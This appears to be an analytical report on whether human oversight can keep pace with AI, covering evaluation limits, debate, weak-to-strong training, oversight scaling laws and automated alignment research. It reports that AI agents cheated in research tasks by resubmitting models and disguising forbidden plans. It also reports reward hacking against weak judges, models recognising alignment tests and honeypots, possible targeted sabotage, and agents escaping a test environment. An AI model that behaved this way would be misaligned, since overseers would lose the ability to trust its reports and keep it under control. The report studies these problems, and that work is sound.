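Time horizons were supposed to avoid this by letting researchers add longer tasks without starting again. But METR says horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks, and its May 2026 figure for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours". Todd's estimate of 40 hours for Mythos is longer than the longest task in the set, which takes a person about 30 hours.

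Adding longer tasks takes a lot of human work. A 40-hour horizon that doubles every four months would reach 320 hours after a year. If researchers measured a model at that level by having three people complete each of 20 tasks of that length, they would need 19,200 hours of skilled work, or about ten years of one person's time. After another year, the horizon would be 2,560 hours, and a single task would take a person working full time about 64 weeks. AI would have improved considerably before the person finished. Researchers could instead estimate how long the tasks would take, but the scale would then depend on guesses.

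Even comparing people with and without AI is becoming harder. METR (2026) found that its trial of software developers was systematically missing the tasks on which AI would help most, mainly because developers had come to expect more from AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may have contributed. The trial therefore probably understated the benefit of AI, and METR expected the problem to get worse as AI improved.

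Benchmarks can overstate progress as well. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known automated coding test. A regulator who relied on the pass rate would have considerably overestimated how useful the models were. It is therefore hard to tell whether an out-of-date measurement overstates or understates what AI can do.

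### Models that can tell what is being tested

Even a test that is hard enough can be misleading if the model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. For a note published on 16 November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor of METR had AI agents investigate 19 alignment tests, which examine how a model chooses to behave, and 36 capability tests, which examine what it can do. They found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. The models often noticed that an environment looked fake, or that a task looked like a honeypot, a trap that offers a chance to misbehave.

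An ability to recognise alignment tests specifically is more troubling than an ability to recognise tests in general. A model that behaved differently in every test might be detected because it performed oddly on ordinary tasks. One that recognised only alignment tests could score well on mathematics and programming and still produce misleading evidence about its behaviour. The METR note concerns what models can recognise, though, and a model that recognises a honeypot may ignore it for good reasons.

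A safety test that finds no problems is hard to interpret. AISI tested whether three Anthropic models would sabotage research and found no sabotage. But it warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that AISI's tests might miss this. Its researchers plan to make the tests more realistic and look harder for failures.

The earlier example of the chase assumed that models hide a fixed share of their capability, but evaluation awareness suggests that the share might rise. Overseers can't reliably estimate that share, because they would normally do so with tests, which the models may recognize.

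Nobody publishes an index of how fast regulators or safety teams improve, as Epoch does for AI capabilities, and incident counts leave out the incidents nobody noticed. So we can say with some confidence that AI has been moving faster than the institutions that oversee it, but not by how much.

### Is deployment the right thing to measure?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think comparisons like the one with six doublings measure the wrong thing. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through society. A new model can arrive in months, but organisations have to change how they work before it makes much difference, and that can take decades. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings and production lines around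 it.

On this view, institutions only need to keep pace with deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect deployment to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, because hospitals and power companies are cautious and already regulated. A system would have to prove reliable in less important work before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions, which would give overseers years to observe it.

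The adoption figures partly support them. In an August 2024 survey they cite, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. Use has grown since then, but much more slowly than time horizons. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. At a four-month doubling time, horizons would have quadrupled in the same period.

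Reliability probably explains much of the difference. The Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued that Mythos's record horizon would not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. A manager deciding whether to let a model run payroll unsupervised will care more about its 99 per cent horizon than its 50 per cent one, and the 99 per cent horizon could be hundreds of times shorter.

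The main problem with the argument is that some serious incidents have happened before deployment in the usual sense. In the July 2026 attack described earlier, the agents broke out of a developer's own test environment, and no hospital or power company had decided to trust them. A developer can also start using a new model for its own research as soon as training ends, without retraining a workforce or waiting for a regulator. Anthropic's staff reported large gains from a model that had not been released to the public.

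Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that internal use is deployment too, by an unusually fast and badly regulated adopter. That seems a good answer, and it would make oversight more manageable. Only a few companies develop frontier models, so governments could concentrate on much faster oversight inside those companies and let courts and most regulators adapt as AI spreads slowly through the economy. The argument would fail where a model can do great harm without being widely adopted, such as by helping a few criminals break into computer networks.

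An overseer working inside a developer has to keep up with the developer's research. METR's visit to Anthropic was fast by institutional standards, and METR had better access than any legislature has had. Over 11 weeks, a time horizon that doubles every four months grows by about 55 per cent. The Indian Express gives training dates for the three unreleased models in the study. One finished training in July, before METR arrived, and the other two probably finished while METR's staff were still there.

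## How well a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system

AI researchers use the term scalable oversight for the problem of supervising systems that are better at the work than their overseer. The best-known proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge. Another is weak-to-strong training, in which a strong system learns from a weaker one's imperfect judgements. Both have worked to some degree in experiments, but results vary so much between tasks that it is hard to say how wide a capability gap an overseer could manage.

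### Why checking can be easier

Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone who is told that they are 83 and 97 can check the answer with one multiplication. Computer scientists call the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly P, and the class of problems whose answers it can check quickly NP. Most believe that NP is larger, though nobody has proved it.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) applied this distinction to AI. People can train a system by demonstrating a task or, if they cannot do it themselves, by judging the system's attempts. For example, someone who could not control a robot's joints well enough to make it do a backflip could still recognise a good backflip. Some work is too hard even to judge, because its flaws are too subtle for a person to notice without help.

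A second AI system could provide that help. A novice at the board game Go cannot tell whether a champion program has chosen a good move. However, if another copy of the program plays out the rest of the game against it, the novice only has to count the score.

### Debate

In the 2018 proposal, two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins while the other loses.

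Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to 1,048,576 (2^20). The first debater gives a total for the whole range and a total for each half. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and the opponent points to a wrong one. The first debater then splits that half in two and gives a total for each part, and so on. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Doubling the range would add one round.

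Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. They offered this as an analogy, since neither people nor real AI systems meet the conditions. In practice, debate depends on their claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they said only experiments could show where this holds.

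The first experiment in "AI safety via debate" used a very simple judge, a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when two debaters competed to choose the pixels. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not invent any, whereas most real arguments leave more room for invention.

One weakness of the original debate proposal was that an honest debater might need an impossible amount of computing power to win. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) later designed debates that the honest side can win with a manageable amount, even against a dishonest opponent that uses exponentially more.

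A dishonest debater can also break an easy question into parts so hard that its opponent cannot find the flaw, even if both know there is one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by changing the burden of proof. One debater breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other estimates the probability that each is true. The first must then show that one of these estimates is wrong. If neither can locate the flaw, the argument fails. This is safer, but it also rejects some correct arguments, those that a small change in the probability of one claim would overturn. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which is a reason for some caution about new guarantees of this kind.

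The most encouraging theoretical results concern how little the judge has to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) have one debater write out every step of a computation while the other points to a step that it says is wrong. The judge checks only that step, and reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits (ones and zeros) for a computation of s steps. For about a million steps, the limit is 23 bits, of which 20 identify the disputed step and three are used to check it. For a computation a thousand times longer, the limit is 33 bits.

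Debate gives the overseer the kind of advantage that code-makers have over code-breakers, because the overseer needs to do far less work than the system it supervises. But this assumes that one debater can find the mistake and will point it out, and that every step is definitely right or wrong, which is rarely true outside mathematics and programming.

### How real judges perform

Experiments with human judges have found a modest benefit from debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but it did not improve when a single AI argued for one of the answers.

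The starting figure is below 50 per cent because about half of the judges held a mistaken belief about the topic, as the researchers intended. The final figure is consistent with 53 right answers from 92 people, too few to be confident that debate made the judges more accurate than a coin toss. Debate did correct some false beliefs, which may matter more to an overseer who starts out misinformed. Accuracy was somewhat higher, at 65.3 per cent, when the researchers combined individual answers and gave more weight to confident judges.

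Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. The better AI judges could already answer most of the questions without the debate, so their results are weak evidence about supervision on questions that a judge cannot answer alone.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. The stronger model in each pair (the proposer) gave an answer, a second copy of it (the critic) agreed or disagreed, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was right. Judges were scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In three pairs, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with a critic than when the proposer argued alone. In the other two, the critic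 made no difference.

The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the criticism instead of summarising it. Debate could help even when the gap in general ability was wide. It helped on logic puzzles, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5 per cent by itself and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved only 12.5 per cent, but it did not help a pair that solved 65.2 and 52.0 per cent of the programming problems. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Still, a capability gap seems to be less of a problem when some of the stronger model's extra ability is used to help the judge.

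Training is a harder test, because the system faces the same judge repeatedly and can learn its weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems using only a weaker model's verdicts. The verdicts became more favourable while the answers became less accurate. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer.

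The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with debate and 72.6 per cent without it, compared with 77.3 per cent when the researchers trained it on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap, or only about two percentage points. Accuracy with debate then stayed near its peak as training continued, which was more useful than the gain itself because a developer without the correct answers would not know when to stop training.

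This success depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the models in some way. But a word limit also prevents a critic from fully explaining a complicated flaw, so overseers may have to miss some of what they need to know in order to keep the critic from overwhelming them.

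### Learning from a weaker teacher

Debate tries to improve the judge's verdicts, while weak-to-strong training accepts that some verdicts will be wrong and relies on the stronger system not to copy the mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), then at OpenAI, used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to label examples, then trained GPT-4 on those labels, errors included. In experiments like this, the student consistently did better than its teacher. A likely reason is that the strong model already understands a good deal about the task, so the labels mainly have to show it what the trainer wants.

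They measured success by how much of the gap between the two models the student recovered:

share recovered = (student − teacher)/(ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score of the same strong model after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student scores 75 per cent and the ceiling is 90 per cent, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

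When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when the training also encouraged it to give confident answers. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot responses people would prefer. This is worrying because developers use such predictions to train models to behave well.

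Burns and colleagues give two reasons their experiment may have been too easy. GPT-4 had learned from text written by people who could do the tasks, and no such text would exist for a task beyond human ability. Future systems may also be very good at predicting human errors. A student that learned to give its teacher's answers instead of the true ones would do well in training and then repeat the teacher's mistakes.

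More recent results are mixed. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that a student often did worse than its weak teachers on examples unlike those in its training. Their method, which uses several teachers and learns which to rely on, beat other methods by over 30 per cent on such examples.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic spent seven days tuning four established methods on a set of human preferences between chatbot responses (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The best recovered 23 per cent of the performance gap between the weaker and stronger models. A method developed by AI agents recovered 97 per cent, but the models were small. When the researchers tried another of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

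All of these experiments needed an answer key to calculate the share of the gap recovered. Overseers who used the method on problems nobody could solve would not know whether they had recovered 97 per cent or 23 per cent.

### Guards and Houdinis

The most direct attempt to estimate how far behind an overseer can be comes from Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard and a Houdini, which tries to defeat the Guard's oversight. Each model played both roles and received a separate Elo rating for each. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

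p = 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

As in chess, equal ratings give each side an even chance.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different chatbots. They expected skill at any game to have two plateaus. Below a certain level of general ability, a player is so bad that being slightly cleverer makes no difference, as with toddlers and chess. Above a higher level, the player cannot get any better, as with adults who have mastered noughts and crosses. Between these levels, skill rises in a straight line with general ability, more steeply for some games than for others.

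They found this pattern in a game in which players take turns to add between one and four to a running total and the first to reach 21 wins. The upper plateau would be very good news for oversight if overseers could find tasks that had one. In the counting game, whoever goes first can win by bringing the total to 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21, and no amount of intelligence would help the opponent. The researchers assumed that there was no such ceiling when they estimated success rates for these four oversight games:

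| Game | The Guard's task | Which side gained more from general ability | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | The judge; the debaters barely improved | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, help to identify a secret killer | The villagers, though the killer also improved | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a harmful flaw hidden in a computer program | The model hiding the flaw | 10.0% |
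| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | The monitor; the escaping AI barely improved | 9.4% |

The percentages for the four games are not really comparable, because the odds of winning by chance differ. The estimate for Debate is about five times the one for Wargames, but it is barely better than chance, since a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. Random players would almost never win the other three games.

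A side that gains more from general ability can still be losing badly. In the Wargames, monitors improved with general ability while escaping AIs barely did, yet oversight's estimated success rate was the lowest of the four games. The monitors must have started far behind. In Backdoor Code, more capable models succeeded more often mainly because more of their altered programs worked. The flaws in their working programs were no harder to detect, so the hiding side's advantage might shrink once every model could write working code.

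The researchers calculated these percentages by extending their fitted lines beyond the data and assuming that overseers would use the best possible number of steps in a chain. The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a spread of 274 points, so no Guard ever faced a Houdini 400 points stronger. The models also misbehaved because they were instructed to, and escaping in a story narrated by another model is very different from escaping from a real company. The study offers a useful way to estimate the chance of success, but its percentages are not forecasts.

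### Chains of overseers

Nested oversight tries to replace one wide capability gap with several narrow ones. A trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which, if it passes, checks the next. Every check has to work, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances that each check works.

Suppose the final system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles. If neither role has an advantage at equal ability, a single check succeeds with probability 1/(1 + 10), or 9 per cent. With two steps, each overseer is 200 points behind and succeeds 24 per cent of the time, but both succeed only 6 per cent of the time.

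If the task gives the overseer a 300-point advantage when the two sides are equally capable, an overseer that bridges a 400-point gap in ability in a single step is 100 points behind overall and succeeds 36 per cent of the time. With two steps, each overseer is 200 points less capable than the system it checks, but the advantage from the task puts it 100 points ahead. Each check then works 64 per cent of the time, and the whole chain works 41 per cent of the time. A third step makes each check more reliable but lowers the chain's chance of success to 38 per cent.

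| Number of steps | Each link, no advantage | Whole chain, no advantage | Each link, 300-point advantage | Whole chain, 300-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 24% | 6% | 64% | 41% |
| 3 | 32% | 3% | 72% | 38% |
| 10 | 44% | 0.03% | 82% | 13% |

Chains help only where the task gives the overseer more than a slight advantage. With these slopes and a 400-point gap, a second step improves the odds only if the advantage exceeds about 174 points. Adding too many links lowers the odds, because every link is another chance to fail and each further division of the gap helps less than the one before.

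Even the best chain in this example fails more often than it works. To succeed 99 per cent of the time, the overseer would need an advantage of about 1,120 points. Engels and colleagues compare oversight with nuclear reactors, for which American regulators want the yearly chance of core damage to be below one in 10,000. An overseer that must repeat the process runs the risk again with each new generation, and they express this repeated risk as a "control half-life".

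Multiplying the chances assumes that the links are independent. If one blind spot caused all the failures, they would tend to happen together, and the chain would do better than the calculation suggests. If small errors at one link made the next overseer less reliable, the chain would do worse. Nobody has tested this with a long chain of real systems.

### Is it impossible in the end?

Some people think human oversight of increasingly capable AI must eventually fail. One of their main arguments comes from the law of requisite variety, which the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby set out in 1956. In its simplest form, if a system can cause D different disturbances and its controller has R different responses, at least D/R different outcomes remain possible. With 1,000 disturbances and 10 responses, that is at least 100 outcomes. To guarantee a single outcome, a controller needs as many responses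 as there are disturbances. More capable AI systems can do more things, so a weaker overseer seems bound to run out of responses.

The law is sound, but it does not require overseers to match the system's intelligence. The formula assumes that, for any given response, each disturbance leads to a different outcome. Overseers can often prevent this. For example, a computer with no network connection gives the same result for every message an AI system tries to send from it. Overseers can also reduce the number of disturbances. If they allow an agent 10 actions instead of 1,000, they may need only 10 responses. And they do not need to force a single outcome if several are acceptable.

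*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) gives a small example of an overseer that does not understand the task. In a simulation, an agent learned an efficient route across a grid, and the researchers then added lava to some of the squares. The simulated human overseer did not know where the agent was going, and when it intervened, it chose at random among the moves that avoided the lava. The agent learned to ask for help near danger and reached its goal without ever entering the lava. But the overseer could intervene only when the agent asked, so the result shows that a much less capable overseer can help an agent that has learned to cooperate, not that it could restrain an unwilling one.

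The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues more broadly that people cannot fully control AI systems more capable than themselves, because they cannot fully predict, explain or verify what such systems will do. Such arguments often draw on Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way.

That theorem covers every possible program, but overseers can run only the programs they can verify and reject the rest, including some that would have been safe. Prover-estimator debate similarly rejects correct arguments that are too delicate. Yampolskiy seems to be right that nobody can guarantee complete control over an unrestricted system of unlimited ability, but overseers may still be able to control a system whose permitted actions they have chosen.

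However, restricting a system makes it less useful, because people want advanced AI largely for things they cannot specify or check in advance. A developer whose system may do only what its overseers can verify will lose some customers to a developer with looser rules. It is also hard to tell how much a restriction rules out. An agent with 10 permitted actions is easy to oversee if they are moves on a grid, but if one of them is sending an email, the agent can write anything to anyone, which restores most of the variety that its overseers removed.

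## What AI tools add to the human side, and what still depends on people

Overseers can use AI too. In the chase formula, tools that halved an overseer's response time would offset a doubling in the pace of AI. Such tools are the main hope for lasting oversight, because the progress that makes frontier models harder to supervise could also produce better supervisors. But AI would have to help overseers about as much as it helps developers, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) treats that as an open question.

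Anthropic already uses an automated reviewer to check every proposed change to its code. According to the company's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot website.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues that the most important work to automate is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The milestone he sets is an AI system that can do this research at least as well as the best human experts. He thinks such a system would be easier to build than a safe superintelligence and could help people build one. If AI speeds up its own development while safety still depends on slow and scarce human researchers, he expects those researchers to run out of time.

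### Automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built from Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small, openly available models.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request disguised to get past its safeguards |
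| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes secret or harmful steps to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | States something false under pressure, despite knowing better |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
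| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

Four agents first surveyed the research on a failure. Five others then worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and submitted its code to a monitor, which was another copy of Opus 4.8. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes and a separate program scored it. The agents could build on each other's results, but they were not allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model. Methods that significantly damaged the small model's general abilities did not count.

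The score on each test was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the method closed, much like the share recovered in weak-to-strong training. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests, which lowers the score when results are uneven. A method that closed 90, 90 and 10 per cent of the gap on three tests would score 43 per cent, compared with 63 per cent under an ordinary average, and a method that made no progress on one test would score zero overall.

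The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and his co-authors compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each researcher had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

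Anthropic does not treat the results of the AI agents and the human researchers as directly comparable, because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, which is most of what the agents did. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the researchers 20 per cent. The first figure averages the final results of several long searches, while the second averages single attempts by six researchers. The agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one.

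The agents also had more chances to be lucky, because their result for each failure was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods all had a true score of 50 and the test had a standard error of 5 points, the highest measured score would probably be about 63. Luck cannot explain the whole result, because the top-ranked method for each of the ten failures also improved the model on the unseen test.

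Surprisingly, agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. People contributed mainly by deciding which failures mattered, how to measure them and what counted as cheating.

The agents sometimes cheated, and a monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Others imitated the format of a test or disguised a forbidden plan. The true rate could be higher, because the monitor was built from the same model as the agents and might share their blind spots. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

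In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten failures in an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After 60 hours it had closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. A weaker system had helped to align a stronger one, but the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch index, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate. The early version had also received some alignment training already, and Anthropic's full training is meant to do more than correct these ten failures.

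### Safety work that is hard to check

Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating safety research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. An experiment can show whether a new training method makes a model harder to jailbreak, and a proof can show that an honest debater has a winning strategy under stated assumptions. Claims about what today's honesty tests imply for a far more capable system are much harder to check. Carlsmith calls work on such claims conceptual research, and people mostly have to evaluate it by thinking about it.

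In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that developers cannot avoid such judgements. Before they release a system, someone has to estimate the overall probability that it is safe. They can't find out by giving a possibly dangerous system the chance to do serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence and decide how much it proves.

Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose ten studies all suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If their errors all come from one shared assumption, the chance is still 20 per cent. Copies of one model may produce thousands of studies, and those studies are especially likely to share assumptions.

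Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to spot than those of human researchers. Training rewards work that looks right to human judges, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people miss. AI may also make mistakes that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, so a reviewer might not think to check for them. For example, an agent might save a test for deceptive behaviour in a file called "scheming_test", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

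Science usually recovers from its mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through a substance called the aether, until later experiments and theory persuaded them otherwise. But developers who wrongly believe a system is safe may release it before anyone discovers the mistake.

Carlsmith proposes automating the checkable research first and using it to improve the methods of checking everything else. AI systems could run far more experiments on debate, on detecting deception and on how training in one situation affects behaviour in another. This seems the right order, but someone would still have to judge whether methods that worked on questions with known answers would work on questions without them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on problems that only experts can judge, which would at least show how often a non-expert overseer gets fooled.

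AI tools could also speed up both capability and safety research yet leave safety further behind, because capability gains are easier to check. Developers can usually measure quickly whether a change made a model more capable, but Chen and colleagues point out that harder alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment on them would take much longer.

### The human bottleneck

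In 1967, the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. If h is the share of the work that people must do unaided, and AI does everything else N times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1/(h + (1 − h)/N)

Suppose an evaluation takes 100 days, and people must do 10 days of the work. If AI does the other 90 days of work ten times as fast, the evaluation takes 19 days. Even if AI does it instantly, the evaluation still takes 10 days, so the speed-up cannot exceed tenfold.

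| Share people must do | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

The same limit applies to AI developers. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, even though Claude writes most of its code. This may be partly because some of the work still needs people. The side that needs people for less of its work can eventually speed up more. If developers need people for 5 per cent of their work and overseers need them for 10 per cent, developers can eventually go 20 times as fast, and overseers only 10 times.

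*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's law to work with AI agents, treats the unfamiliar part of a task as the part that people must do. It also notes that people can use agents to do more in the same time instead of finishing sooner. An evaluator might run 1,000 routine tests in a week instead of 10. This would help find rare faults, provided that interpreting the results did not create a lot of new work for people.

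The tenfold limit assumes that every project needs human and machine work in fixed proportions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a more general limit for AI research, in which unlimited computing power can multiply what people achieve alone by at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 0, more AI work cannot make up for less human work, and automating 90 per cent of the tasks gives Amdahl's limit of 10. If σ is 0.5, the limit rises to 100.

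Overseers could ease their limit in the same way, by running many more automated tests and asking people for fewer judgements. But some human judgements are needed because nobody trusts the tests enough, so an overseer that replaced those judgements with tests would speed up by doing less of its job.

### Code review under pressure

Software companies have already faced this choice. Programmers usually submit a change to a program as a "pull request", which a colleague reads before the change is added. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer wanted AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

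The company did not reach its target until the tenth month. By April 2026, developers were submitting 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown by only half. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.

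People did more careful reviewing in total. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end, so the number with a human reviewer's comments rose from about 39 to 65. But the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

The code did not obviously get worse. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, which suggests that the AI reviewers were useful or that much of the earlier human review had been unnecessary. He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and is weak evidence of how easy the code will be to maintain. They studied a single company that was unusually keen on AI, and its developers chose when to start using the tools.

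Evidence from other software projects is broadly similar. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. In a typical period, people reviewed AI-written changes about 8 percentage points less often than other changes. The difference disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so it may reflect the habits of a few active people. Among developers who ran fleets of agents, however, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent to below 30. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of the accepted open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

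These organisations produced more than people could read and let the share that people read fall, without having to decide to give up human oversight. AI overseers could do the same, and their records might look reassuring for years if serious failures were rare.

### What it costs to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, explain why this might happen across the economy. They expect the cost of automating a task to fall as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result depends on people:

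cost of verification = wage × time until the truth is known/experience

It can take a fraction of a second to find out that a program fails to run, or years to find out whether an investment was good. An experienced person can often predict the outcome without waiting, but may be expensive. If one expert judges twice as fast as another but charges three times as much per hour, verification costs 50 per cent more.

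The danger lies in work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. A company may profit from automating it anyway, because other people bear part of any harm. Catalini and colleagues recommend making companies liable for such harm and treating verification tools as a public good.

They also think the supply of human verifiers will shrink. Junior lawyers and programmers learn by doing routine work, so companies that automate this work may have fewer experts to check it in 20 years. Today's experts also record their judgements as they correct AI systems, and developers can use those records to replace the experts.

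This is a theoretical model, so it cannot show how large any of these effects will be. Catalini and colleagues may also be too pessimistic about using AI to check AI, which they regard as a source of false confidence, since a critic sometimes helped a weaker judge considerably in the debate experiments. But their concern that similar systems make similar mistakes applies to the AI code reviewers and research monitors that companies already use.

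### Why public bodies may fall behind

Public bodies often adopt AI more slowly than the companies they regulate. The UK's National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies in 2023 and found that 37 per cent were using AI, typically for only one or two purposes. About 70 per cent said a lack of skills was holding them back. In 2025, a parliamentary committee reported that an estimated 28 per cent of central government computer systems were outdated, and that about half of the digital and data jobs advertised in 2024 had gone unfilled. Adoption has probably risen since then, but other employers still want people with the right skills.

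Regulators also get the best tools later. A developer's staff can use a new model before its release, while a ministry may first need to take bids from suppliers, check where its data will go and connect the model to a decades-old computer system. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, the EU's AI Office has to draw much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates.

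Some of this caution is justified. Australia's Robodebt scheme used an automated calculation to demand money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. A regulator that relied on a faulty AI system could similarly punish the wrong company or approve a dangerous model. People affected by a regulator's decisions are also entitled to an explanation.

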